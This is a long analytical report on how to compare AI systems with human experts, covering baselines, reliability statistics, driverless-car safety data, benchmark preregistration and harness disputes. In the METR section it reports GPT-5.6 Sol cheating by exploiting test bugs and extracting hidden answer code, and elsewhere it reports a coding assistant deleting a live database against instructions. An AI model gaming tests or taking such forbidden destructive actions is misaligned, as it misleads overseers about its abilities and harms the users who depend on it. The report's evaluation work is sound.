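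Spending on tests could also have distorted the comparison. Physicians who spent more tended to be more accurate, and OpenAI's o3 model without MAI-DxO spent $7,850 per case, against the physicians' $2,963. But MAI-DxO reached 79.9% on a budget of about $2,400, so higher spending doesn't explain its lead. According to VirasoroVirtual, the newer GPT-5 alone scored 78.9% at about $8,400 per case. Adding MAI-DxO saved about $3,000 but raised accuracy by only four points, so most of the accuracy came from the underlying model.

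Opportunities to practise were less equal. Microsoft's team could use 248 of the cases to develop and adjust MAI-DxO, and kept the other 56 hidden for the final test. The physicians worked only on those 56 and never learned whether their diagnoses were right, so they had no chance to discover, for instance, that the journal favours rare diseases and that ordering one more test is often wise. Giving them a few practice cases with the answers shown would have taken little effort and made the comparison fairer.

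The preprint's headline figures compare MAI-DxO's performance on all 304 cases with physicians' performance on 56 of them. This mismatch did not help the AI, because the AI systems tended to do better on the 56.

Even the best physician was right only 41% of the time, and luck may have helped. If all 21 physicians had been equally good and each had done the average of 36 cases, the top score would still have been about a third by chance. A tester who wants the best individual as the standard should choose that person using one set of cases and measure their accuracy on another. Otherwise good luck will make the standard too high.

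### Paying experts to prepare

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) did much more to get good performances from its human participants. It tests one part of research taste, the ability to design informative experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. Each of its eight tasks is a problem in AI research, such as choosing training data for a language model. The person or model being tested describes the experiments, and a separate coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, runs them, so being a good programmer gives no advantage.

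The 24 human participants had research experience directly related to their tasks, and each was paid to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours and write a short literature review before starting. People and models then had the same coding agent and the same limits of 40 hours on one graphics processor and 120 hours of elapsed time. At least two people attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. A model's score was its average over six runs per task, so the test compared the model's average performance with the best human attempt.

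Jaffe and Sherburn measure efficiency with

compute multiplier = processor time the expert needed to reach a score / processor time the model needed to reach the same score

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed less than half as much processor time as the best experts. This lead is much smaller than the one in Microsoft's result, but it is better evidence that a model has matched experts, because the experts had done related research and were paid to prepare, whereas Microsoft's generalists faced cases that would usually go to specialists.

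"Best attempt" is still less demanding than it sounds. If each of the 24 people did one of the eight tasks, there were about three attempts per task. The best of three random draws from a group falls, on average, at the group's 75th percentile, and the best of two at its 67th. It takes nine draws to reach the 90th percentile, which is DeepMind's threshold for an expert. Recruiting more people would therefore raise the standard without any individual getting better. Taking the best attempt on each task also creates a composite expert, since no one person achieved all eight results.

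Even with equal limits, the model's runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts'. Jaffe and Sherburn think matching the spending could substantially improve the models' results. They also chose problems with quick feedback and easy verification, which may make models look better than they would in ordinary research. They barred people from using AI to design experiments or interpret the results, which was necessary to measure human taste. But a laboratory deciding whether to let a model choose its experiments would want to compare the model with researchers who have their usual AI tools.

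These choices depend on what the tester wants to know. If she wants to compare abilities, she should equalise whatever isn't part of the ability, as Jaffe and Sherburn did with coding. If she is deciding which service to buy, she should let both sides work as they normally would and compare what each delivers for its price.

### Information that only the expert has

Even a well-chosen baseline can't show whether replacing the expert would lose useful information. A doctor may notice that a patient is pale or frightened, but an algorithm that reads only the medical record can't use this unless someone writes it down. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a statistical test for whether experts use information that an algorithm lacks.

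Let *X* be the information available to the algorithm, *Y* the outcome and *Ŷ* the expert's prediction. The test starts from the hypothesis that

*Y* is independent of *Ŷ*, given *X*

The hypothesis is that, once we know what is in the record, the doctor's decision does not help predict what will happen to the patient. To test this, researchers find pairs of patients whose records are identical or nearly so. They toss a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap the doctor's two decisions, then measure how well the shuffled decisions fit the outcomes, and repeat this many times. If the doctor used nothing beyond the record, the swaps should make no difference on average. If her real decisions fit better than almost all the shuffled versions, she probably knew something that was not in the record. For example, if the real decisions fit better than all but nine of 999 shuffled versions, the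 p-value is (9 + 1) / (999 + 1), or 1%.

Comparing accuracy can't answer this question. Suppose 100 emergency patients have identical records and 30 of them need hospital treatment. An algorithm that sees only the record must treat all 100 alike. If it sends everyone home, it is right 70 times. A doctor who examines them admits 58, including 28 of the 30 who need treatment, so she is right 68 times:

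| | Right decisions | Patients wrongly sent home | Patients admitted unnecessarily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm, sending everyone home | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| Algorithm, admitting everyone | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| Doctor | 68 | 2 | 30 |

The algorithm scores two points higher than the doctor, but only the doctor can tell many of these patients apart. No algorithm limited to the same record could do so, with any amount of training data. A hospital that replaced her with the algorithm because of its higher score would send home 28 more patients who needed treatment.

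Alur and colleagues found something similar in real emergency-department data on physicians deciding whether to admit patients with acute bleeding in the digestive tract. A standard screening score was arguably more accurate than the physicians, but their decisions appeared to contain information that the score did not use.

The test can make a doctor seem to have private information when the paired records are only roughly alike and she has simply noticed a difference between them. A non-significant result may mean only that the researchers had too few pairs. A significant result shows that the expert's judgement could improve on the algorithm, but not how to combine the two or whether doctors who see the algorithm's advice would still contribute what they know.

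Written simulations can't provide this evidence. In Microsoft's study, a language model gave physicians and AI systems the same kind of text, and in Brodeur and colleagues' emergency-department experiment, both worked from the record. This made the comparisons cleaner but denied physicians anything they might have learned by seeing the patient. Microsoft's planned study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston could restore some of that information. According to VirasoroVirtual, patients who consent will receive their usual care and also interact with the system, so researchers can compare its recommendations with those of doctors who have met the patient. If the researchers also record outcomes, they could apply Alur and colleagues' test to patients whom the system couldn't distinguish but doctors treated differently.

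## Does good average work show reliability?

A test with fair judges and a suitable human baseline usually produces an average, such as a win rate or a percentage of correct answers. People who rely on the work also need to know how often it goes badly wrong. In the invented letter-writing example, System A earned higher marks than the doctors but made more dangerous mistakes. A system can also have a high win rate despite making such mistakes.

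Suppose an AI system and a lawyer review the same 1,000 contracts. For each contract, a judge who doesn't know who wrote which review picks the better one, with no ties. She notices every serious error, and if only one review has a serious error, she picks the other.

| Reviews of the same contract | Contracts | AI preferred | Lawyer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sound | 962 | 700 | 262 |
| Serious error by the AI only | 28 | 0 | 28 |
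| Serious error by the lawyer only | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Serious errors by both | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 1,000 | 709 | 291 |

The AI's win rate is 70.9%, but it makes 30 serious errors to the lawyer's 10. The judge made no mistake, but a win rate counts every contract equally, so a contract lost to a disastrous mistake lowers it no more than one lost to a clumsy paragraph. If the AI stopped making serious errors, its win rate would rise only to about 73%.

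Whether a client should choose the AI depends on how much harm a serious error does. When both reviews are sound, the AI's is better 700 times and worse 262 times, a net gain of 438. But the AI also makes 20 more serious errors. It is therefore the better choice only if the loss from a serious error is less than about 22 times the gain from having the better of two sound reviews. Missing the deadline to end an expensive lease could easily cost the client more than that.

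### Succeeding every time

A good average is also less impressive when a system has to succeed repeatedly. If an agent has a 90% chance of success on each run, and the runs are independent, its chance of eight successes in a row is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. If a company gave the agent one job an hour, fewer than half of its eight-hour days would be free of failures. The agent would have to succeed on about 98.7% of jobs to raise that share to 90%.

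An agent's repeated runs of the same task are not independent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, its average success rate was 50%. At that rate, independent runs would produce eight straight successes only 0.4% of the time. For a task picked at random from this group, the actual chance of eight straight successes would be about one in three.

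This helps a customer who needs the same few jobs done every day, because trial runs will show which ones to hand over. But if a project needs eight different tasks of this kind to all succeed, and the customer can't tell in advance which ones GPT-5 will fail, the project's chance of success is still about 0.4%.

Rabanser and colleagues measured consistency and related properties in 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, the newest of which include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used 165 general tasks, such as browsing the web and handling files, and 26 airline customer-service tasks, leaving out 24 other airline tasks in which earlier researchers had found errors. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers then reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random, changed the format of the data, and asked the agents how confident they were. They calculated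 twelve measures of reliability from the results.

Newer models were much more accurate but only slightly more reliable overall. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on the general ones. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again. Most handled broken tools and altered data formats well, but many did worse when the researchers rephrased the request. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task.

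An agent's consistency score can fall when the agent gets better. A new version that succeeds in four runs out of five scores lower than an old one that always failed, though every user would prefer the new one. Agents may therefore have improved even if their consistency scores stayed flat. This problem doesn't affect the finding that agents often fail tasks they have already solved. Agents could be even less consistent in ordinary use, because Rabanser and colleagues turned off the models' deliberate randomness wherever they could.

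### METR's 50% and 80% time horizons

METR's time horizons show what happens to measured ability when the required success rate rises. METR pays skilled professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. It then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% horizon is the length of task at which the predicted chance is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it is 80%. A curve of this kind can be written as

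P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for *t* gives the longest task an agent can do at a required success rate *P*:

*t* = *h* × ((1 − *P*)/*P*)^(1/*b*)

METR put GPT-5's 50% horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. Later models have exceeded the range the test can measure. Since May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR has warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The table assumes that *b* is 0.86, which makes the 80% horizon a fifth of the 50% horizon. The actual slope differs between models, so the lower rows are illustrations, not METR's measurements.

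| Required success rate | GPT-5 | A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 h 17 min | 16 h |
| 80% | 27 min | 3 h 12 min |
| 95% | 4.5 min | 31 min |
| 99% | 39 seconds | 4.6 min |

On these assumptions, a model that succeeds half the time on jobs that take a person two days would succeed 99% of the time only on jobs that take a person less than five minutes. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. If one task in a hundred had a faulty answer key, even a perfect agent would score only 99%.

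METR has found very similar trends in the 50% and 80% horizons and expects the same at higher success rates. If that holds, rapid growth in the 50% horizon is good evidence that the stricter horizons will grow too, with a lag. In the table, the 80% horizon reaches a given length 2.3 doublings after the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon 7.7 doublings after. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, and METR found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when software scores it.

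### What a clean record proves

A tester who cares about rare errors can count them directly. But even a record with no errors proves less than it seems to. If the true rate of serious errors is *p*, and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the error rate at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

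*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, if a system makes no serious errors in n test cases, we can be 95% confident that its serious error rate is below about 3/n. GDPval's human-graded set has 220 tasks, so a system that made no serious errors on it could still be making one in every 73 cases, or 1.4%. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases with no serious errors. If the system makes one, the 3 becomes about 4.7, and the tester needs about 4,700 cases.

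Repeating the same tasks doesn't solve this, because an agent that avoids an error once will often avoid it again on the same task. Three attempts at each of the 220 tasks are therefore weaker evidence than attempts at 660 different tasks. A few repetitions also show little about any single task. METR runs each task six times, and six successes out of six are compatible with a failure rate as high as 39%. The bound also applies only to the version tested, and only if future tasks resemble the test tasks.

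Testing alone is an impractical way to show that very rare disasters are rare enough. According to Rabanser and colleagues, the US Federal Aviation Administration aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Demonstrating that would take three billion flight hours without such an error, or more than 340,000 years for one aircraft. Regulators therefore also require evidence about how a system works, such as proof that flight-critical software always behaves the same way under the same conditions. Similar evidence is much harder to produce for a language model, because its developers train its behaviour instead of specifying it step by step.

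### The driving record

Driverless cars have the best record of rare failures of any AI system that works without constant human help. In the 2016 RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated how much driving would prove them safe. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that their rate was no higher, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death, as the rule of three predicts. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

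Even good cars will sometimes be involved in fatal crashes, so Kalra and Paddock also asked how many miles it would take to measure the death rate to within 20%. If the cars were as safe as human drivers, it would take 8.8 billion miles, during which 96 people would die. The same fleet would need about 400 years to drive that far. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to say something useful about the injury rate.

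Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. This almost equals RAND's figure, but it doesn't settle the question about deaths. RAND's calculation requires miles without a fatal crash, while Waymo's main results combine deaths with serious injuries. RAND's death rate also covers all American roads, but Waymo's comparison excludes freeways.

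The evidence on more common crashes is strong. Waymo calculates that its cars had 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It reports 55 fewer crashes, which implies that about 58 were expected and three occurred. If the human benchmark is correct, so few crashes would be unlikely if the cars' true rate were above about 15% of the human rate.

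Peer-reviewed results cover fewer miles. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano and colleagues, analysed 56.7 million miles and found significantly lower rates of crashes with any injury, with serious injury or death, and with airbag deployment. It also sorted the crashes into eleven groups to check whether a good overall rate hid a weakness in one of them. The rate of injury-causing crashes between vehicles at intersections was 96% lower than the human benchmark, and no group was significantly worse.

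Waymo supplied its own mileage for these comparisons, and its researchers did much of the analysis. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) has since made an independent comparison, reported in the preprint *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). Companies must report even trivial contacts involving driverless cars, while people leave many of their own crashes unreported. To account for this, the researchers read descriptions of 736 incidents and kept the 22% for which they judged that a reasonable person would have called the police. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars without a human driver, in about 50 million miles (Carrier Management, 2026). Waymo's resulting rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers (Smart Cities Dive).

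That reduction depends on a subjective judgement, but it isn't very sensitive to it. Even if the researchers should have counted 50% more of Waymo's crashes than they did, the reduction would still be about 53%. The results for single cities are less certain. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports a reduction of 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and a crash rate slightly higher than the human one in Austin, though on a small sample.

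Robotaxis also differ from ordinary cars in ways that could make the comparison unfair in either direction. Driverless cars often travel empty, which lowers the number of people who can be hurt (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). But Waymo's cars do more of their driving late at night and in dense areas, where people crash more. In *Do time of day and day of week matter*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues estimate that human drivers with Waymo's mix of times and places would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the general population. After adjusting for this mix, these Waymo researchers found 90% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries over 127 million miles.

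There is good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers on city streets, but the evidence about deaths is still incomplete. Few other uses of AI could produce comparable evidence soon, because crashes are unusually visible and a federal order requires companies to report them.

### Severity, doubt and shared errors

Even a reliable count of failures doesn't measure how bad they are. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most failures of AI agents are harmless but a few are catastrophic. This makes average harm very hard to estimate. If 99% of failures cost $100 and 1% cost $1 million, the average is about $10,100. But a tester who observes 30 failures has a 74% chance of seeing only $100 failures, and would then estimate the average at $100.

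Rabanser and colleagues mention a catastrophic failure in which Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. In their tests, recent models broke rules less often than older ones, and high-severity violations were rare. But their severity scale gives a low-severity violation 0.25 points and a high-severity one 1 point. Deleting a database can be far more than four times as bad as a minor slip, so a tester should report the worst failures individually as well as scoring them.

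It also matters whether a system signals doubt when it is likely to be wrong. Suppose the AI that made 30 serious errors in 1,000 contract reviews gives each review a confidence score. If 24 of the errors are among the 100 reviews with the lowest scores, a lawyer who checks those 100 carefully can reduce the errors that reach clients from 30 to six, which is fewer than the lawyer in the example made. If the scores are unrelated to the errors, checking 100 reviews will catch about three errors.

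Rabanser and colleagues separate this ability, which they call discrimination, from calibration. An agent is well calibrated if, for example, it succeeds on 80% of the tasks to which it assigns 80% confidence. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. But an agent that assigns 97% confidence to every review, and is right 97% of the time, is perfectly calibrated, yet its confidence scores don't help the lawyer choose which reviews to check. Discrimination has generally improved on the airline tasks but not on the general ones, where some of the newest models do worse than older ones.

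Finally, a count of failures doesn't show whether they will happen together. Copies of one model share the same blind spots, while doctors' blind spots vary with their training. Suppose a new drug is dangerous when taken with an old one, and each of 1,000 clinics sees one patient who takes both. If every doctor independently has a 1% chance of missing the danger, about ten patients will get the wrong advice, and the number will hardly ever exceed 20. If all the clinics use the same model, and there is a 1% chance that it doesn't know about the interaction, most likely no patient will get the wrong advice, but there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 will.

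The expected number of errors is ten in both cases. The second is more dangerous if hospitals can cope with ten poisonings but not with a thousand. In the second case, a patient who seeks a second opinion at another clinic will also get the same wrong answer. However, once the developer discovers a shared error, it can correct every copy at once. The contrast is less extreme in practice, because real doctors share some errors and copies of a model can answer differently when users describe a case differently. A tester should still look for conditions that could make every copy fail, such as a new drug or a change in the law.

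### Research agents that could do the engineering

Good performance on the parts of a job doesn't guarantee good performance on the whole. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when new data differ from the data a model was designed for. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, web access and separate credit for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the resulting papers as if for a conference.

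The agents completed all of the engineering, although most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People intervened to fix a bug in the software that ran the agents, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. But the authors scored the agents' two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

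The agents failed because of a few early decisions, not an accumulation of small technical failures like those of the agent that succeeds nine times in ten but rarely gets through eight jobs. They began with sensible hypotheses, similar to those in the paper, but dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours after weak tests on small datasets. Neither fundamentally changed direction afterwards, although both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A test that scored each engineering step, or supplied the hypothesis in advance, would not reveal this kind of failure.

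The agents could also send drafts to a separate AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the authors later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of rethinking the research. It isn't clear how good the AI reviewer was, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejected everything would also have been right about them.

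Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Each reviewer had already answered the question in their own way and might have been unsympathetic to a different approach. Kirgis and colleagues think the papers were too poor for this to have changed the verdict, and have released the reviews and most of the other material so that outsiders can check. When they repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, nearly all the failures recurred. They didn't ask other human researchers to attempt the questions in six days, so the study shows that the agents fell short of a conference standard but not how they compare with qualified people working to the same deadline. They plan to test newer models, which may do better.

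### Whether human experts have to meet the same standard

Defenders of AI can reply that nobody asks human experts for this kind of proof. A newly qualified surgeon has not completed 3,000 operations without a serious error, and by the rule of three, a surgeon with 50 clean operations could still plausibly have a failure rate of 6%. Expert review is unreliable too. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which two NeurIPS committees judged the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, complains in the association's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect driverless cars to be flawless but quietly accept the deaths that human drivers cause.

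Perfection is the wrong standard. If driverless cars crash a third as often as people, keeping them off the road until they never crash would cause more crashes. The human record may not be a high enough standard either. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) argues that this standard is far too low and that public transport is much safer than any car. It adds that crash counts leave out other harms, such as driverless taxis blocking emergency vehicles. These are good reasons to want better transport, but a passenger choosing between two taxis still benefits from the safer one.

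The reply is weaker as an argument for demanding no more evidence from an AI system than from a person. Hospitals have followed surgeons' results for decades. A new surgeon has had the same training as her predecessors, has operated under supervision, and will probably make the kinds of mistakes they made, so their history supplies much of the evidence that her own short record lacks. A new model has no comparable history. Its predecessor's record helps, but developers can change a model's behaviour far more between versions than medical schools change their graduates from one year to the next.

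The number of people affected also justifies testing an AI system more extensively than a doctor. A doctor who seriously harms one patient in 1,000 and sees 3,000 a year will harm about three people in her first year. A system with the same error rate that handles three million cases a year will harm about 3,000. Testing the system on 3,000 cases first might reveal the problem and would use only a thousandth of its yearly workload, whereas the same test would take a single doctor a full year.

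The amount of proof required should also depend on who checks the work. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent which fails unpredictably on one task in ten may be a useful assistant, because a person can reject its mistakes, but is unacceptable if it acts alone. This is sensible as long as the person catches the mistakes, and the radiologists and teachers who accepted wrong advice show that people often don't. For harms as rare as road deaths, no feasible test before release could be large enough. The only practical way to get the evidence is then limited use with compulsory reporting, which is reasonable to start if the system already causes the more common harms less often than people do.

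## What a fair threshold test must fix in advance

Serious errors in most professional work are far more common than road deaths, so a test before release can often include enough cases to count them. But the test won't settle whether an AI is as reliable as an expert if people can still argue about its rules once they know the result.

### Complaints about moving the threshold

Supporters of AI complain that critics raise the standard whenever a machine meets it. *AI Evaluation* (2014) calls this the "AI effect", in which people stop regarding a task as a problem for AI once a program solves it without general intelligence. Chess lost much of its standing as a sign of thought after IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. In *Nature*, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*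 (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) credits language models with "expert level" performance and calls hypotheses that retreat before each new success "a dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism".

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus in turn accuse Chen and colleagues of changing the definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). They argue that the term originally meant flexible competence in many environments, including unfamiliar ones, and that Chen and colleagues can declare success only because they have replaced that meaning with good results on tests.

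A claim that a machine can do a defined task is easier to settle than a claim that it is intelligent, as long as nobody redefines the task afterwards. Many people once thought a machine would need general intelligence to play chess well. Deep Blue showed that it didn't, which gave them good reason to trust chess less as a test of intelligence, but Deep Blue could still beat the world champion. Tax accountants would be redefining the task if, once a machine filled in tax forms correctly, they said the real skill had always been advising the client.

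Another complaint is that developers choose tests they can pass. *GardenBench* (2026) points out that a company can publish results only for the benchmarks on which its model does well. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) adds that benchmark designers may pick examples that favour one kind of system, sometimes unintentionally. Some evidence suggests that this hasn't distorted the overall picture. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared estimates of models' abilities from nine benchmarks that AI labs had optimised for with estimates from ten that they hadn't. It found no statistically significant sign of optimisation or strategic reporting. But a comparison of nineteen benchmarks could easily miss a moderate effect, and an average over many models is weak evidence about any one company's launch.

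Some benchmarks also need correcting. It would have been wrong to keep trusting SWE-bench Verified after OpenAI's audit found tests that reject correct fixes. But OpenAI audited problems that models often failed, so it was likely to find mistakes that had hurt the models. Problems that models passed may contain the opposite mistake, a test that accepts a wrong fix. A fair correction would cover both kinds of mistake, and the people making it wouldn't know which system had given which answer.

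### What registration can and cannot do

Advance registration answers part of each complaint. Before anyone sees a result, the tester publishes the pass rule with a date that outsiders can verify. Critics who accepted the rule can still argue that the test was too easy, but they have to admit that the system passed. A developer who must register every attempt can't hide the failures. The tester can still correct a flaw in the rule, but has to publish the verdict under both versions.

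A company could register an easy test and pass it without cheating, so someone else has to approve the design. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) calls for a public plan before anyone builds the test, which also makes it harder to pick tasks after seeing what a model can do.

Medical researchers have long registered clinical trials, and many psychologists adopted the practice after a large project in 2015 repeated published experiments. Of the original studies, 97% had reported statistically significant results, but only 36% of the repeats did. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, cites these figures and argues that experiments on AI leave researchers even more room to choose, because another run costs pennies. She simulated an experiment on anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a number one has just seen, in 2,430 versions that varied the model, the instructions,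 the treatment of outliers and other choices. Some versions showed strong anchoring and others strong anchoring in reverse, so a researcher who reported only a few could have supported either conclusion.

Vaccaro wants researchers to register the exact model version, the full prompt, the limit on retries and how they will treat refused or garbled answers. Researchers should also disclose how many prompts and models they tried while designing the experiment, in Vaccaro's view. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to say which results would have changed their conclusion, and whether they registered that interpretation in advance.

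A fair test must also fix in advance how repeated attempts count. Suppose a system that deserves to fail has a 2.5% chance of passing by luck. If its developer can take the test ten times and publish the best result, that chance rises to 22%. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) would prevent this by having the tester set a limit beforehand on the total chance of a lucky pass, and counting every audit that starts, including abandoned ones, toward that limit. A developer who wanted ten attempts would then have to meet a stricter standard on each, which such a system would have about a 0.25% chance of passing by luck.

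### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

When one of a test's rules hasn't been settled, the choice of rule can reverse the verdict. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, and the score depends on how efficiently a player solves them compared with people. In September 2026, the non-profit that runs it published two headline scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%.

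Both cases used the same model but different harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that controls what it remembers and which tools it can use. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models to preserve their hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

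| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With a pass mark of 90%, Astra would fail at every setting in the first column and pass at every setting in the second. The headline scores are also the best of six, and ARC Prize uses a single run, so some of the variation within each column may be chance.

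OpenAI had already objected to the official harness in July. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), two OpenAI staff members explain that the harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. When they kept the reasoning and condensed the history, an earlier model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%; that model was GPT-5.6 Sol. They argue that these settings match how customers use the model.

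This objection is fair if the claim is about the product that customers use, but a common interface is better for comparing models from different companies. The tester must state which claim is being tested and register the harness before the runs begin, because otherwise people will compare scores from different tests. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large gain over Sol.

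The registration should also set spending limits. ARC Prize's testing policy caps a run at $10,000, but the costs ARC Prize lists for Astra range from about $17,000 to $50,000. The policy may be out of date, but if a tester enforced such a cap for one system and waived it for another, the comparison would be unfair.

ARC Prize settled one important question in advance by saying, when it launched ARC-AGI-3, that a near-perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI. At Astra's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he believed OpenAI had reached AGI, though he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Because of its earlier statement, ARC Prize could decline to call Astra AGI without moving the threshold.

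### GPT-5.6 Sol's three time horizons

METR (2026) faced a different unsettled question when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The model often cheated, meaning that it exploited a bug in the test or used a method that the task ruled out. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the model's 50% time horizon under three ways of scoring these attempts:

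| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

If a company had promised a horizon of at least 40 hours, the model would have failed by the first estimate and passed by the other two. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust. A rule requiring the lower end of the interval to exceed 40 hours would have been harder to exploit, since the model fails it whether METR counts the cheating as failure or excludes it.

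METR's standard rule, which counts cheating attempts as failures, is the right one for a test of reliability, because a customer who pays for a program has no use for a copied answer key. The rule may understate what the model could do if it tried to solve the task honestly. But when METR left those attempts out, it lost all its data on several of the longest tasks. The tester also has to register the instructions in advance, because METR thinks their exact wording can affect how often a model cheats.

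### A test for an AI tax preparer

Suppose a company sells an AI system that prepares personal tax returns and wants to advertise it as equal to a qualified preparer. The system interviews a client, reads her documents and produces a return for her to sign. The details below are invented, but each one rules out a way of reaching the wrong verdict.

The registered claim covers employees, pensioners, and people with one small business or one rented property. It excludes foreign income, trusts and disputes with the tax authority. These limits stop the company from claiming that a pass on simple returns also covers hard ones, and stop critics from citing failures at work the system was never meant to do. Preparing a return for someone outside the limits counts as a serious error. If the system turns away someone inside them, the return counts as unacceptable work, because otherwise the system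 could pass by refusing every difficult client.

The cases come from new clients at many tax practices during the current filing season. Their documents can't have been in the training data, so the system can't score well by remembering them. Old files would hide any failure to ask the right questions, because they contain only what an earlier preparer thought to ask, though they would be cheaper to use. The tester randomly assigns each client who agrees to take part to the AI or a human preparer, so that neither is given the easier returns. The tester also records how many clients decline, because those with complicated tax affairs may be more likely to do so.

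The human baseline is the service that the system would replace, in this case the work of qualified preparers in ordinary practice. The tester selects preparers at random from a professional register, since volunteers may be unusually confident or skilled. The preparers charge their usual fee, use their usual software and reference books, and may ask a colleague, so that the AI doesn't win because the people worked under a handicap. They may also use any AI tools they normally use, except the system being tested.

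Preparers from other firms grade the work. Software first puts every return and covering letter into one format, to keep graders from favouring or penalising a machine's work. Before opening a return, a grader reads the client's documents and lists what the return should contain, which makes her less likely to accept a plausible mistake. She then says whether she would sign the return as it stands, and guesses whether a person or a machine prepared it. The guesses show how well the blinding worked, but they can't reveal a preference that all the graders share.

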